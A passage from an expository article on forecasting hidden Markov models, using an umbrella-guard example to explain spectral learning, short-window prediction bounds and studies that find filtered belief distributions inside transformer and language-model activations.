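Starting from a forecast of 0.55, the rules give 0.639 and then 0.657 after the two mornings with an umbrella, and 0.463 after the morning without one. These match the filter's forecasts, but the rules don't refer to the weather. Each rule divides the probability of today's observation followed by an umbrella tomorrow by the probability of today's observation, which is the definition of conditional probability.

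The guard can learn the constants by counting. In a long record from the original model, 63.91 per cent of mornings with an umbrella are followed by another such morning, and 42.01 per cent are followed by two in a row. For mornings without an umbrella, the figures are 44.11 and 26.77 per cent. The numerator of the first rule is a straight line in u, and the only line through both pairs of numbers is 0.77u − 0.072. The second rule then follows, because whenever there is an umbrella tomorrow, today either has an umbrella or doesn't.

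This is the smallest case of *spectral learning*. Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2008), in *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models*, give the general method, which needs only the frequencies of single observations, pairs and triples:

1. Arrange the frequencies of pairs in a table, with one row for each possible second observation and one column for each first observation.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition, which finds the few combinations of observations that carry information from one step to the next. With m hidden states there are m of them.
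3. Use the triples to compute one m × m matrix for each possible observation.
4. To forecast, multiply the current list of m numbers by the matrix for the new observation and rescale.

Unlike EM, this method needs no starting guess and cannot get stuck at a local maximum. Hsu and colleagues prove that the data and computation it needs grow only polynomially, and that the error of its one-step forecasts stays bounded however long the series runs. Their proof mainly requires that no state's observations look like a mixture of those from other states. The transition table must also have full rank, which excludes weather decided by an independent coin toss each day. If two states produce the same observations but lead to different next states, a version of the method that counts longer blocks of observations can still tell them apart.

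With a short record, the estimated matrices are inaccurate, and the method can produce "probabilities" below 0 or above 1. A filter with estimated parameters still produces probabilities between 0 and 1.

The method still represents the hidden state indirectly. Hsu and colleagues show that the m numbers are an invertible linear function of the predicted state distribution. For the guard, u = 0.2 + 0.7 × (probability of rain tomorrow). To convert u back into a probability of rain, the guard would need the 0.2 and the 0.7, which the method never estimates. *Spectral Learning of Hidden Markov Model Predictive State Representations* (Johnson, 2012) describes this as a trade-off in which the method cannot answer questions about hidden states but has a simpler model to learn.

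Recent versions replace the matrices with neural networks. *Generative sequence modeling for infinite memory processes via predictive states* (2026), for example, trains a recurrent network to minimise its squared prediction errors and uses the network's output as the predictive state.

### A short window of recent observations

An even simpler method keeps no state. It looks at the last few observations and forecasts whatever has usually followed them in the past. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proves that this can work nearly as well as the exact filter on average.

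Suppose the observations come from a hidden Markov model with at most n states. Compare two forecasters of the next observation. One knows the model and the entire past. The other sees only the latest ℓ observations, but knows the true probabilities of what follows each such window. Averaged over time, the second forecaster's KL loss relative to the first is at most

(ln n) / ℓ.

A window of (ln n)/ε observations is therefore enough to keep the average loss at or below ε. With two states and ε = 0.01, this is (ln 2)/0.01 = 69.3, so 70 observations are enough. The length does not depend on how slowly the state changes.

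The proof compares two forecasters over any block of ℓ steps, one who knows everything before the block and one who sees only the observations since it began. Whenever the first has an advantage, the next observation gives the second some information about the earlier past. These advantages add up to at most ln n, because the past affects the block only through the hidden state at its start, which has at most n values. The average advantage per step is therefore at most (ln n)/ℓ. A window that always contains the last ℓ observations is at least as good as one that starts empty with each block.

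The guard needs far fewer than 70 days. Forecasting 0.55 every morning does 0.021 worse on average than the filter. A forecast that uses only the latest observation, 0.639 after an umbrella and 0.441 otherwise, reduces that gap to about 0.001.

The theorem also covers chains that never forget their starting state, such as the one with a permanently wet or permanently dry climate. Old observations are evidence about the climate, but recent ones provide the same evidence. In 70 mornings, the guard would expect about 53 umbrellas in the wet climate and 24 in the dry one, so a single window is nearly always enough to identify the climate.

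#### Where the short window falls short

Learning what follows each window can take an impossible amount of data, because there are 2⁷⁰ possible windows of 70 mornings, more than a billion trillion. Sharan and colleagues show that, for some hidden Markov models, no efficient method can forecast well from much less data, assuming that a certain class of constraint problems is as hard as computer scientists believe. They also prove that, for some models, no window much shorter than (ln n)/ε achieves the same accuracy. Spectral learning needs less data because its conditions exclude the hardest models. A forecaster who already knows the parameters avoids the problem by running the filter, which needs no table of windows.

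The guarantee also covers only average error. Suppose a warning light comes on once in a thousand steps, and its meaning depends on a setting from long before the window began. A forecaster with a short window could be badly wrong every time the light comes on and still have a small average loss. Sharan and colleagues raise this problem. They regard average error as a sensible measure for financial prediction, but suggest that progress on long-range structure in language may need a different one.

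### Filtered distributions inside neural networks

If good forecasts depend on the filtered distribution, a system trained only to forecast might learn to compute it without being told about hidden states. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested this with transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol from a hidden Markov process with three states, then used linear regression to look for the filtered distribution in the 64 numbers that the network holds at each position in its last layer. The filtered distributions of this process form a fractal when plotted, and the regression recovered the same fractal from the network. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled which distribution belonged to which input. In a second process, many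 different filtered distributions give the same forecast for the next symbol but different ones for later symbols. The network still represented these distributions differently. Distances between its internal representations matched distances between filtered distributions (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-symbol forecasts (R² = 0.31).

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, found similar structure in six openly available language models that had received no special training on such processes. Each language model read 20,000 symbols from one of 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. After the first 15,000 symbols, a linear regression on the network's internal activity recovered the filtered distribution with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Overwriting the relevant part of that activity with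 a different filtered distribution moved the network's forecasts towards those implied by the new distribution, while inserting a random distribution did not. Forecasts from Qwen3.5-9B, the main model in the study, were typically only about as accurate as forecasts from a window of three to five symbols, although its internal activity contained enough information to do better.

The networks may still be storing something else from which the filtered distribution is easy to calculate. Balcells and colleagues controlled for the most obvious alternative, the next-symbol forecast and its logarithm, but could not exclude others. They also chose processes that the models could predict well. Their experiments do not show whether the networks use the extra information, which predicting the next symbol does not require, to forecast later symbols.
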